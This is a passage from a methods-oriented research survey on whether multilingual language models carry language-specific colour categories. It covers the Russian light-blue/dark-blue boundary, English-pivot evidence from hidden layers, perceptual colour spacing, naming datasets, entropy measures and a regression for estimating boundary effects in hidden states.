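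How much people use each language probably also matters. Russian speakers who emigrated to the United States as adults kept both words for blue. Those who emigrated when young came to use *siniy* for blues in general and *goluboy* only for certain light shades. A model like EuroLLM, which learned from far more English than Russian, may resemble the younger emigrants. It could show a smaller gap at the Russian boundary than a model trained only on Russian, and a researcher without such a model for comparison could mistake a weak boundary for none.

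Separate models, one for each language, would correspond to monolingual speakers. They can show how large the gap becomes when a model learns only Russian. But their hidden states cannot be compared number by number, because each model arranges its numbers differently during training. A researcher has to compare the pattern of distances within each model instead. Unless the models are also matched in training data, size and fine-tuning, the effects of those differences cannot be separated from the effect of language.

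Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, varied both the model and the language. They gave American models (GPT-4o and DALL-E 3) and Chinese ones (ERNIE 4.5 and iRAG-1.0) eight tasks that psychologists use to compare East Asians with North Americans, with prompts in English or Chinese. They ran each combination 100 times. None of the tasks involved colour, and they measured only the models' outputs.

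Neither the model's origin nor the language of the prompt consistently reproduced the differences found between people. In one task, the model chose which two of three things, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog, go together. East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky, and Americans more often pair it with the dog. On a scale where higher scores mean more pairings like the seagull and the sky, the American model scored 8.10 and the Chinese model 6.04, the reverse of the human pattern.

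Each model's score on this task changed by about 1.5 points when the prompt language changed, but in opposite directions. The Chinese model scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English. The average scores were 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English, which implies that the American model scored about 8.90 in Chinese and 7.30 in English. The two changes nearly cancelled out in the averages, so a colour experiment with several models should give the Russian and English results for each one.

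In the same study, Hu and colleagues asked the Chinese model in English how often it would ideally feel various calm, pleasant emotions, and the model gave the highest rating in all 100 runs. They attribute this to the further training that companies give a model after its main training to make it a helpful assistant. This further training could also make a model's colour names more uniform, so a version from before that stage is a better choice where one is available. The 100 runs are repeated samples from a single model, so they can show how that model tends to answer, but they are not equivalent to answers from 100 speakers.

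Matched models, such as the bilingual ones that researchers trained in 2026, remove most of the unwanted differences. But testing whether one model can hold two category systems still requires a multilingual model, and matched models trained on a single language to compare it with.

### The English pivot

If a multilingual model processes Russian through English-like states, the boundary between *goluboy* and *siniy* might be missing from most of its layers. In 2023, before anyone had tested for this kind of processing, an Estonian news report said that a model thinks in English and translates into Estonian at the last moment.

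Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, tested the idea on the Llama-2 models, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. They used the logit lens, which converts hidden states from earlier layers into next-token probabilities as if they came from the last layer. This shows which word the model would produce if it stopped at each layer.

Each prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower), for the model to translate. In the largest model, with 80 layers, the lens did not pick out any particular word in the first 40. From layer 41 to 70, the English word "flower" ranked highest, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word ranked highest only in the last ten layers.

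Wendler and colleagues measured how much of each hidden state bears on the choice of the next word and found that the amount was low until the last ten layers. They suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to others because the model has learned from so much English. They did not conclude that the model translates into English first. This matters for colour because a concept that lies close to the word "blue" need not cover the same shades as the word, and the study did not test the range of things its concepts covered.

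The semantic hub hypothesis of Wu and colleagues extends this idea to other models and to images, sound and computer code. It proposes that a model maps different kinds of input into one shared space in its middle layers, and that the most common language in its training text shapes this space. Across 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, the hidden states of translations were closer to each other than those of unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, its hidden states from layer 17 to layer 31 were closer to the English version of the next word than to the Chinese one. When Baichuan-2, which learned mostly from Chinese, processed English text, its hidden states were closer to the Chinese word. BLOOM, whose training languages were more balanced, had no clear dominant language in the middle layers, but translations were still close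 together.

Wu and colleagues also changed the hidden states to test whether the model uses the shared space. While Llama-3 was continuing a Spanish or Chinese text, they added the difference between the states for "Good" and "Bad" to its hidden states. This made the continuation more positive, and the English words generally worked about as well as their Spanish or Chinese equivalents.

Neither study shows how a model behaves when its training is spread more evenly across languages. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared Aya-23, which was trained on a more balanced mix of 23 languages, with Llama 3.1 and a version of Llama-2 adapted to Chinese. All three translated words from English into Chinese. The logit lens showed mainly English in Llama 3.1 until the final layers, and mainly Chinese in the adapted Llama-2. In Aya-23 it showed several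 languages between layers 20 and 27, including Japanese, which was not part of the task. English was still the strongest, so balanced training weakened the English pivot but did not remove it.

Across 54 translation tasks, the output language affected these results more than the input language. The output language made a significant difference for 12 of the 13 languages tested, and the input language did for 7. A colour experiment should therefore separate the language of the context from the language of the answer, for instance with Russian prompts that ask for an English colour name.

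The evidence for the pivot also depends on how it is measured. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applies two methods to the same hidden states: the logit lens, and a comparison with the typical states of each language. The logit lens found much more English, most noticeably in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama 3.1. The comparison more often picked the language of the prompt. The study can't settle which method is right, because nobody can observe a model's internal language directly.

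*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) offers other evidence, which does not rely on the logit lens. It compared a model's hidden states in English and in other languages, and found them most similar for languages with plenty of training text. This fits an English-centred space, but it could also mean that the model has learned those languages better.

In *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?*, dnhkng argues against the idea that models pivot through English. In four models, including Chinese ones, sentences on the same topic in different languages were closer in the middle layers than sentences on different topics in the same language. dnhkng reasons that the Chinese models should be organised differently if the shared space were English. But a space that leans towards each model's main language would produce the same pattern, and Baichuan-2 has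 such a space. The margin was also narrow, at 0.902 against 0.891 in one model. The sentences were about subjects that translate easily, like photosynthesis and cooking. A model can distinguish these subjects in every language and still divide blue differently in Russian and English.

### What each answer predicts, layer by layer

A colour code's tokens enter the model as the same numbers whatever text comes before them, so all three answers predict identical distances at the start. Loyola and colleagues' colour descriptions gave different patterns even at the first layer, because their wording differed between languages. With codes, any later difference between Russian and English text must come from the context.

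The answers then diverge. The table splits shared categories into two cases, with two blues or with one.

| Answer | Where the extra gap appears | Is it there when no colour name comes next? | Naming in Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, with light and dark blue separate | In both languages, in the same layers | Yes, in both languages | Correct |
| Shared, with one blue | Nowhere | No | Confuses *goluboy* and *siniy* |
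| Follows each language | In Russian text only, from the middle layers on | Yes, in Russian text | Correct |
| Shared, relabelled at output | In Russian text only, in the last layers | No | Correct |

If the model pivots through English, we would most naturally expect it to represent a single blue in its middle layers. If it still names Russian colours correctly, it must separate the two Russian blues later, which would match relabelling at output. Measuring the colour representation at a point where no colour name follows helps to distinguish relabelling from categories that follow each language.

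A researcher also has to know where the last layers begin. In the model examined by *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), the logit lens gave Cyrillic script a probability of at most 0.10 up to layer 23 during translation from English into Russian, then 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33. The probability of Latin script began to rise at layer 16, well before that of Cyrillic. Swapping hidden states between prompts gave mostly the same order. In that model, a gap found only in Russian text would be hard to explain as relabelling if it appeared at layer 16, but would fit that explanation well if it first appeared at layer 25.

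These layer numbers don't carry over to other models. Llama-2's largest version changed to Chinese at layer 71 of 80. A researcher should find the changeover in the model under test before looking at any colour results, using words unrelated to colour. Because the methods disagree so much, the researcher should use more than one. The Russian gap may also start small in the middle layers and grow towards the end. That would point to a mixture, in which the context shifts the categories a little and choosing a word then sharpens them.

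## Choosing the colours and measuring how each language names them

The boundary effect is the extra distance between the model's hidden states for two colours on opposite sides of a lexical boundary, compared with two equally spaced colours on the same side. Measuring it requires a scale of colour differences that doesn't depend on any language, so that the pairs can be equally spaced, and a record of where speakers of each language switch from one colour word to another.

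### Equal steps in a colour space

Equal steps in an RGB code don't look equal to people, so researchers choose colours in a perceptual space such as CIELAB, which gives each colour three coordinates. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The a* coordinate runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b* runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). In its simplest form, the difference between two colours, ΔE, is the straight-line distance between them:

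ΔE = √((L₁ − L₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²)

A just-noticeable difference is the smallest difference that people can reliably see. Loyola and colleagues put it at a ΔE of about 2.3 under controlled conditions.

A researcher who wants seven blues from light to dark can give them all a* = 0 and b* = −30, and set L* to 78, 70, 62, 54, 46, 38 and 30. Only lightness changes, so neighbouring colours have a ΔE of 8, which is more than three just-noticeable differences, and colours two steps apart have a ΔE of 16.

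Equal distances in CIELAB correspond only approximately to equal perceived differences. Mylonas, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Colour in Translation*, used a newer space, CAM16-UCS, in which a just-noticeable difference is about 1. A step of 8 therefore represents a different perceived difference in each space. A researcher can calculate the distances in both and check that the result doesn't depend on which space is used.

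The model should still receive the colours as RGB codes. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 named colours less like people when given CIELAB coordinates instead of hex codes (RGB codes written like #5C84B4, the middle blue of the seven). The researchers suggest that the model had seen many more hex codes because they are common on web pages. Conversion to RGB rounds each colour to whole numbers, so it is worth converting the codes back to check the spacing. Mylonas and colleagues did this with their own grid of colours and accepted errors of up to one just-noticeable difference.

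A model could have memorised the names that web pages give to particular colour codes, such as "navy" for #000080, without learning anything about the shades around them. Marjieh and colleagues faced a similar problem with musical pitch, because the model might have looked up frequencies in a table of notes. They shifted each frequency at random by up to a tenth of a semitone, and GPT-4's judgements still correlated with people's at 0.95. Shifting the colour codes slightly at random would be a similar check.

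Even a perfect CIELAB series is evenly spaced only for human eyes. A text model reads characters, so it may place two of the seven blues further apart for reasons unrelated to vision or colour words. The baseline in a second language allows for this.

### Both sides of the boundary, and a range without one

If the Russian boundary falls at the fourth blue, the researcher compares the third with the fifth, which lie on opposite sides of it. The first and third form a pair on the lighter side, and the fifth and seventh form a pair on the darker side. All three pairs have a ΔE of 16.

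One series may not be enough, because boundaries don't always follow the axes of a colour space. Greek also divides blue into light (*galazio*) and dark (*ble*), and Mylonas and colleagues report that this boundary runs diagonally across lightness and the blue-yellow dimension (b*), so the lightness at which speakers change words depends on how strong the blue is. Several parallel series, each at a different b* value, would show whether the same is true of Russian.

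The control range should have the same spacing as the test range, but in a region that none of the tested languages divides. Researchers working on Russian usually choose greens. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* used greens to show that Russian-style labels had changed the blues specifically. *Cognition does not automatically influence perception* also used greens as a control when it recorded Russian speakers' electrical brain responses to unexpected changes of colour. The response to a change between *siniy* and *goluboy* did not differ reliably from the response to a change between dark and light green. Without the greens, any response to the blues could have been wrongly attributed to the Russian words.

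The control range of greens needs a naming test too, because speakers may divide it between several words. Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable*, asked 92 people at a university in Almaty to name 18 colours in Kazakh, Russian or English. Of the answers for green samples, about 70% were in Russian. Across all languages, 66% of the answers for these samples fell under "green", and another 12% under a separate heading for lettuce green, which includes the Russian *salatovyy*. Answers for one light green were split between green, lettuce and lime, so a researcher who used that shade in a "same-side" pair might test a second lexical boundary by mistake.

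A stronger design uses two boundaries, each found in only one of the languages. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* describes colours used in earlier experiments with speakers of English and of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea. One series had seven hues centred on the English boundary between green and blue, all called *nol* in Berinmo. The other had seven hues centred on the Berinmo boundary between *wor* and *nol*, all called green in English. The hues were equally spaced, with the same lightness and saturation throughout. If English speakers do better at the first boundary and Berinmo speakers at the second, the result is hard to explain by the spacing of the colours or by a general difference between the groups.

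Vietnamese is a more practical choice than Berinmo, because a language model has probably read almost no Berinmo text. When Niedermann, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Studying the Effect of Globalization on Color Perception using Multilingual Online Recruitment*, asked Vietnamese speakers for single-word colour names, the most common answer for at least 140 of 330 samples was *xanh*, which covered both green and blue. GPT-4 used it for a similar number. Vietnamese speakers can specify leaf-coloured or sky-coloured *xanh*, but when they use single words, a series from green through light blue to dark blue has no boundary in Vietnamese, compared with one in English and two in Russian. A model whose categories follow the words should show the same pattern.

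### How an uneven array builds the answer in

A natural mistake is to choose the best examples of *goluboy* and *siniy* and a few close neighbours of each. Suppose the neighbours are 8 apart and the two best examples are 24 apart. If distances between the model's hidden states are proportional to the colour differences, they might be 0.08 within each group and 0.24 across the boundary. The extra 0.16 comes entirely from the choice of colours.

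Testing the same colours in English doesn't always remove the problem. Suppose Russian text increases every distance between colours by 20%, whether or not the colours fall on opposite sides of the boundary. The distances become 0.096 and 0.288, and the extra distance rises from 0.16 to 0.192. Subtracting the English result leaves 0.032, which looks like a boundary effect only in Russian. With equal steps, all the distances would be 0.08 in English and 0.096 in Russian, and the extra distance would be zero in both.

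Saturation causes a similar problem. Many naming studies use a set of 330 Munsell samples. According to *Delving Deeper Into Color Space*, every chromatic sample in the set has the highest saturation available for its hue and lightness. That maximum varies across the set. In discussing colour naming among the Hadza of Tanzania, *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (Lindsey, Brown and colleagues, 2016) describes an association between the samples' saturation and how people named them. Toganas and colleagues found that 74% of answers for strongly saturated samples matched the hue the researchers had assigned, compared with 25% for weakly saturated ones. If the light blues in an array were vivid and the dark ones dull, people would name the dark ones less consistently whatever their language.

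The number of similar colours in the array also matters, as Lucy and Shweder showed for Heider's samples. The range of shades that people see matters too, since it moved the Russian boundary in Martinovic and colleagues' study. With a model, a researcher can avoid the range effect by presenting each colour in its own prompt.

### Where the human naming data come from

The largest dataset is the World Color Survey, which Brent Berlin, Paul Kay and William Merrifield began in 1976. According to *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals*, it covers 110 unwritten languages, with an average of 24 speakers for each. Every speaker named the same 330 samples, shown one at a time in a fixed random order. The samples were 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten neutral shades. The data have been public since 2003.

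The survey is the best record of how much colour vocabularies can differ, but it's nearly useless for locating a model's boundaries. It doesn't include Russian or English, and the unwritten languages it covers have supplied little or no training text. Its 330 colour samples have been more useful than the answers, because later researchers have given the same samples to speakers of written languages and to models.

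Niedermann and colleagues collected colour names online from 2,280 people in 22 languages, including 141 Russian speakers and 302 English speakers, all of whom had grown up with one language. Each person named 50 of the samples with a single everyday word, and each sample received about 13 answers per group. In the Russian map, *goluboy* and *siniy* were each the most common name for 30 samples. The participants used their own screens, which the researchers couldn't calibrate, but the English map agreed well with one made in a laboratory.

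This is the most useful of these sources for comparing Russian with English, but its naming rules and the number of answers per sample affect the boundary. People had to avoid compound words, and the researchers merged any remaining compounds into the main term, so the Dutch *donkerblauw* (dark blue) became *blauw* (blue). These rules favour languages whose speakers have separate short words for light and dark blue. Thirteen answers can give a sample's most common name fairly reliably, but they are too few to show with much confidence whether its naming is split 70/30 or 50/50.

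*Colour in Translation* fills some of these gaps. Mylonas and colleagues asked speakers of American English, British English, French, Greek and Himba, a language of Namibia, to name 600 colours in their own words. The colours include dull ones that the 330 samples leave out. Participants saw each colour against neutral grey, because dark colours are harder to tell apart on white and people need a grey background to recognise shades such as brown. The dataset has 70,052 answers after cleaning. It has no Russian, but its Greek data would support the same experiment with *galazio* and *ble*.

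Mylonas and colleagues also counted how many names each language needs to cover all the colours. They trained a program to predict the most common name at 7,072 points in colour space, and kept the names it predicted for at least four points. American English needed 47 names, British English 32, Greek 32, French 27 and Himba 7. The low Himba count is robust, since other prediction programs gave 6, but the order of the two kinds of English depends on the program. A different one gave 32 names for American English and 34 for British English. Counts like these can show that a language divides colours coarsely, but they don't show where the boundaries lie.

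Toganas and colleagues' 2026 experiment has similar limits. Participants could answer in whichever language and with as many words as they liked, and some gave answers such as "the colour of a tennis ball". But the experiment included only reds, yellows and greens, and the researchers merged answers from all three languages into one list of categories before analysing them. Only 56 of the 975 answers were entirely in Kazakh. The study is useful for choosing a control range and for seeing how saturation affects naming, but it can't show whether Kazakh and Russian speakers draw different boundaries.

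Some datasets have too few answers for each colour to measure how much speakers agree on its name. For example, Loyola and colleagues used a collection of free names with 200 usable Russian answers for 195 colours, so almost every colour has only one answer.

### Measuring codability in a model

Researchers ask many speakers to name a colour when they study people, but they ask a model many times and record how its answers vary. Niedermann and colleagues collected 50 answers per colour from GPT-4, and *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* collected 100 from each model. Marjieh and colleagues collected 10, and made the model choose from a list of 15 names in a new order each time. More answers give a steadier estimate. If a model's true rate for a name is 90%, the typical sampling error is 9.5 percentage points with 10 answers, 4.2 with 50 and 3 with 100.

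Agreement, the simplest score, is the share of answers that use the most common name. Entropy uses all the names. If p is the share of answers for each name, then

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum is over all the names, and entropy is measured in bits. Low entropy means high codability. When every answer is the same, the entropy is 0. When the answers split 90/10 between two names, the common name contributes 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.137 and the rare one 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.332, for a total of 0.47 bits. An even split between two names gives 1 bit.

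Entropy can distinguish colours that have the same agreement. If half the answers for a colour are "blue" and half are "turquoise", agreement is 50% and entropy is 1 bit. If half are "blue" and the rest divide equally among five other names, agreement is still 50%, but entropy is 2.16 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of names, which is 2 for the first colour and about 4.5 for the second.

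The table gives invented results for the seven blues in Russian.

| Colour | L* | *Goluboy* | *Siniy* | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 70 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | 62 | 90% | 10% | 0.47 |
| 4 | 54 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 5 | 46 | 10% | 90% | 0.47 |
| 6 | 38 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 7 | 30 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Entropy is highest at the boundary, where the two names are equally common. If the model calls all seven colours "blue" in English, every entropy is 0, so by this measure English names the blues better than Russian does. Lantz and Stefflre found the same flaw in agreement scores. A researcher can correct it by using the same answers to calculate how likely a listener is to pick the right colour after hearing its name. In English, a listener who hears "blue" and guesses among the seven has a 1 in 7 chance of being right, or 14%. In Russian, the shares for *goluboy*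 add up to 3.5 colours, so a listener who hears it for colour 1 has a 1 in 3.5 chance, or 29%. For colour 4, the chance is only 14%, as in English. Researchers should report this score alongside entropy, because the two can rank the same colours in opposite orders.

Entropy also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Sampling at temperature T raises the probability of each option to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two names differ in a single token, a 90/10 split at temperature 1 becomes roughly 96/4 at 0.7, and the entropy falls from 0.47 to 0.25 bits. Marjieh and colleagues and Niedermann and colleagues both sampled names at 0.7, so a model's entropy is not directly comparable with people's. It is safer to compare how the colours rank by entropy, or to compare the same model's entropy in two languages at one temperature.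 A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can use them directly instead of sampling names.

The wording of the naming prompt can create or remove a boundary in English. When *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* let models answer freely, one called a wide range of blues "blue", while another divided them into "light blue", "blue" and "dark blue". If the prompt allows only one word, the second model's distinction disappears. It makes sense to run both versions, since only the single-word version matches the online human data, but it hides any distinctions the model makes with modifiers.

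### How closely models name colours as people do

GPT-4's colour naming is fairly close to people's in both English and Russian. Marjieh and colleagues compared it with that of 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers on the 330 samples. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which checks whether colours that share a name for people also share one for the model. A score of 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

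| | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| People in a laboratory study | 0.73 to 0.75 | no data |

Like Russian speakers, GPT-4 divided the blues into *siniy* and *goluboy*, but at a slightly different point. Its most common name was *siniy* for 18 samples and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for people. The totals are similar, at 51 and 55, so the simplest explanation is that GPT-4's boundary lies further towards the dark end. GPT-3.5, which had no training on images, made a similar distinction. As Marjieh and colleagues note, the Russian names are consistent with categories that differ by language, but also with shared categories that have different labels.

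Across the 22 languages that Niedermann and colleagues tested, GPT-4 tended to use more colour terms in languages where people also used more, but the correlation was modest (0.39). GPT-4 used more names than people did in almost every language, many of them rarer words such as "burgundy" and "maroon". It also gave far fewer different answers for any one colour. Part of that difference may come from the temperature setting, and part from taking all 50 answers from a single model.

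Models that process images name typical colours well and other colours less well. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, the models matched English speakers' names for 83 to 100% of the 111 samples that people name most consistently. On all 330 samples, they matched the predictions of two computer models of human naming 64 to 83% of the time. The boundary experiment depends on the less typical colours, because colours near a boundary are poor examples of either name. In the same study, the models shared 21 colour terms when asked in English, 22 in Chinese and 8 in Russian. One model with weak Russian is enough to lower the shared count, so the Russian result doesn't show that every model is weak in Russian.

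*Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested 162 image-text matching models on 100 colour-related words, and compared their errors with how often one person disagrees with the others. This is a better baseline than perfect agreement, which people don't reach either. Most models did worse than the human baseline, and their uncertainty didn't match people's disagreements.

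Other researchers have tested whether a model's colour vocabulary is efficient, meaning that it conveys as much as possible about colours for its complexity. In *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) ran an English naming study with Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3.3, and found that Gemini's names aligned well with those of native speakers. They also simulated how invented colour vocabularies change as models repeatedly learn and pass them on. *Evolution and compression in LLMs* reports the research with more models. The vocabularies became more efficient, but only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the range of complexity found in human languages, while the other models moved towards simple systems. Efficiency is weak evidence about any particular boundary, because the English and Russian systems can both be efficient. But a model that tends to simplify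 might drop the *goluboy*/*siniy* distinction.

Mylonas and colleagues found the clearest mismatch. They had Claude Sonnet 4 translate 138 colour names and then give its best RGB example of each translation. It mostly gave the same values for equivalent words in every language, including (0, 0, 255) for "blue", the French "bleu" and the Greek "ble". On average, its examples were 17 to 19 just-noticeable differences from the best examples of English, French and Greek speakers, and 28 from those of Himba speakers. These results would fit a model with one set of colours and several sets of labels. But the researchers asked for the examples in the same conversation as the translations, which may have made the model more likely to repeat its answers. They also tested the centres of categories rather than their boundaries, which can differ even between languages with the same best example of blue.

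These studies tested models from 2020 to 2025. Newer models may name colours much more like people do, so the scores are mainly a guide to what can go wrong.

### Whose boundary to use

GPT-4 places the Russian boundary at a darker shade than Russian speakers do. The researcher can classify colour pairs by either boundary, and the choice can determine the result.

Suppose Russian speakers change words at colour 3 in the table and the model changes at colour 4. By the speakers' boundary, colours 2 and 4 are on opposite sides and colours 4 and 6 are on the same side. But the model uses each word half the time for colour 4, while colours 2 and 6 are clear examples of different words. Even if its hidden states followed its own Russian words exactly, the two pairs could be equally far apart, and a researcher using the speakers' boundary would find no boundary effect. Using the model's boundary,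 the researcher would compare colours 3 and 5 with the pairs on either side and find that 3 and 5 are farther apart.

The main analysis should therefore use the model's own boundary, as Winawer and colleagues used each person's own boundary to sort the trials. The researcher should fix that boundary before looking at any hidden states, because otherwise it would be easy to choose the boundary that gives the largest gap.

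The researcher still needs the speakers' boundary to check that the model uses the Russian words as Russian speakers do. Individual Russian speakers' boundaries in the 2007 study varied by about two squares out of 20, and a model whose boundary falls within that range names the colours as a Russian speaker might. If the model's boundary falls far outside the range, a boundary effect would show that its hidden states follow its own use of the words, but would be weak evidence about the categories Russian speakers hold. Where the two boundaries differ, the researcher can report an analysis using each one, since the colours between them show which boundary the hidden states are closer to.

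### What another domain would need

Running the experiment in a domain other than colour would need a way to describe the items without the words under test, a way to space them in equal steps, and languages that divide the range differently.

Pitch meets the first two conditions. Marjieh and colleagues gave models frequencies in hertz and converted them to semitones with p = 12 log₂(f/440) + 69, so that each doubling of frequency is 12 equal steps. GPT-4's similarity judgements correlated at 0.92 with people's. Loudness can be specified in decibels. Neither pitch nor loudness is an obvious replacement for colour, because a researcher would first have to find two languages whose everyday words divide the scale in different places. Taste fails one of the first two conditions, because the study described tastes with words like "salt" and "sugar", which are the kind of word the experiment is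 meant to test.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists other areas that languages divide up efficiently, including containers, animals, personal pronouns and grammatical markers of number and tense. Number and tense look promising because a quantity can be given as a numeral or as dots in an image, and an event's distance in time as a number of hours, without using the grammatical form being tested. Some languages have a special form for exactly two things, while English has only singular and plural, so the gap between two and three could serve the same purpose as the gap between two blues. Containers would need images or measurements of height and width. Animals are harder because there is no simple scale for measuring the distance between a cat and a dog.

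## Measuring categories inside the model

The naming test shows where the model changes from one word to the other. To find out whether its internal categories change at the same place, a researcher measures the distances between the model's internal representations of the same colours, using Russian and English text that contains no colour words. The researcher then checks whether the distances are larger across the Russian boundary.

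### From colour codes to distances

The researcher places each colour code in several neutral sentences, called carrier sentences, such as "The box in colour #5C84B4 weighs two kilograms" and a Russian translation with the code in the same place. A sentence or two in the same language comes first, so that the model has processed some Russian or English before it reaches the code. Seven blues, seven greens as a control range, eight carrier sentences and two languages give 14 × 8 × 2 = 224 prompts. One carrier sentence per language would not be enough, because its content might favour certain shades. A sentence about jeans, for example, might affect dark blues more than light ones.

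A tokeniser usually splits a colour code such as #5C84B4 into several tokens, so the researcher has to decide which token's hidden state to use for the colour. In this code, 5C gives the amount of red, 84 the green and B4 the blue. Since later tokens don't affect earlier ones in most current models, the state at "5C" cannot reflect how much blue the colour contains. Only the state at the end of the code can reflect the whole colour. Averaging over all the code's tokens mixes that state with others that reflect only part of the colour.

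Evidence from other tasks also gives little reason to average over the prompt's tokens. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave a language model 1,024 image captions and asked it to imagine each scene. They then checked whether captions of similar-looking pictures had similar hidden states. Averaging over the prompt's tokens worked no better than taking a single token near its end. Averaging over the model's reply worked much better, with an agreement score of 0.41 against 0.18. A colour experiment can't use that method, because the model may write "blue" in its reply, and the test is meant to exclude colour names.

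Activations at the last token may also reflect whatever the model is about to write. In Loyola and colleagues' colour descriptions, using only the last token cut the best match with human colour distances from 0.22 to 0.04 in Mistral but raised it from 0.19 to 0.23 in Qwen. One solution is to measure at both the last token of the code and the next word, such as "weighs". That word is the same for every colour, so any difference between colours there must have come from the code. A boundary that appears at both places is more convincing than one that appears at only one.

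The researcher then averages each colour's hidden states over the eight sentences in one language, which gives one list of numbers for each colour, language and layer. Next, the researcher subtracts the average state of all the colours in that language, to remove whatever the language adds to every colour, before calculating the cosine distance between each pair of blues. Both languages need the same set of colours for the subtraction, because the average depends on which colours are included. Seven blues form 21 pairs, and Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers plus the input layer, so there are 21 × 17 = 357 distances in each language.

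A prompt containing only the colour code would probably lean towards some language, most likely English, so it would not serve as a language-neutral baseline. Martins and Dunn found a similar lean in Llama 3.2 1B, using 70 sentences that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese. They adapted the sentences from news sources in the two languages, and native speakers of each confirmed that they were correct. The hidden states for these sentences were closer to typical Portuguese in the first layers and closer to typical Spanish from layer 4 on.

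### Comparing whole sets of distances

A hidden state in this model has 2,048 numbers and a CIELAB colour has three, so they can't be compared number by number. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they compare brain recordings with computer models, and Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed comparing distances instead in *Representational similarity analysis*. The method describes a representation by a table of the distances between its responses to a set of stimuli (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*). Two tables can be compared if they cover the same stimuli, whatever produced the responses.

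*Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) divides the analysis into three steps. The researcher calculates the distance between every pair of stimuli, measures, usually with a correlation, how well a theory predicts those distances, and tests whether one theory predicts them better than another. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) applied the method to colour in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* They compared the distances among English colour words in text-trained models with those among the colours in CIELAB.

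However, a single correlation for the whole table can miss a boundary. Suppose that in English text each step along the series of blues adds 0.10 to the distance between hidden states. In Russian text the distances are the same, except that pairs on opposite sides of the boundary are a further 0.05, or half a step, apart. Leaving out the fourth blue, because the model uses both words for it, gives 15 pairs, and the rank correlation between the Russian and English distances is 0.997. Almost anyone would conclude that the categories are the same in both languages. The correlation is this high because pairs on opposite sides of the boundary are mostly far apart already, so the extra 0.05 hardly changes the ranking of the pairs.

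### The boundary effect

A regression can estimate the boundary's contribution separately. For each pair of colours,

distance = a + b × ΔE + c × opposite

Here ΔE is the difference between the two colours in CIELAB, and "opposite" is 1 if they lie on opposite sides of the lexical boundary and 0 otherwise. Fitting the regression gives the values of a, b and c that best match the distances. The boundary effect is c, the extra distance between two colours on opposite sides after accounting for ΔE. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, used a similar regression to look for category boundaries among numbers.

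The relevant measure is the boundary effect in Russian text minus the boundary effect in English text. A positive effect in Russian text could have other causes, such as the digits of the codes, but most of these would also affect the English result.

The following numbers are invented. They are the distances, at one layer, between hidden states for colours two steps apart in a series whose Russian boundary is at the fourth blue.

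| Pair of blues | Position | Russian text | English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Same side | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 and 4 | One colour is on the boundary | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 3 and 5 | Opposite sides | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 4 and 6 | One colour is on the boundary | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 5 and 7 | Same side | 0.20 | 0.20 |

All these pairs have the same ΔE, so the boundary effect is the opposite-side distance minus the same-side distance. It is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 in Russian and 0.22 − 0.20 = 0.02 in English, a difference of 0.08.

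Subtraction works less well if all distances are larger in one language. If Russian text doubled the English distances, to 0.44 and 0.40, the boundary effect would be 0.04 in Russian and 0.02 in English, a difference of 0.02 with no change in the categories. Dividing each effect by the same-side distance corrects for this, giving 10% in both languages. In the table's example, the corrected effects are 50% in Russian and 10% in English, so the conclusion is the same with or without the correction.

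Using all the pairs, not just those two steps apart, gives more data but can introduce an error. The regression fits a straight line between distance and ΔE, but hidden-state distances may level off as ΔE grows. Suppose they grew with the square root of the number of steps, from 0.10 for one step to 0.14 for two and 0.24 for six, with no boundary anywhere. For the 15 pairs described earlier, the regression would still give a boundary effect of about 0.011, because most of the widely separated pairs are also opposite-side pairs, and c absorbs part of the curve. The researcher can replace the straight line with a separate baseline for each number of steps, so that the regression compares opposite-side pairs only with same-side pairs of equal spacing.

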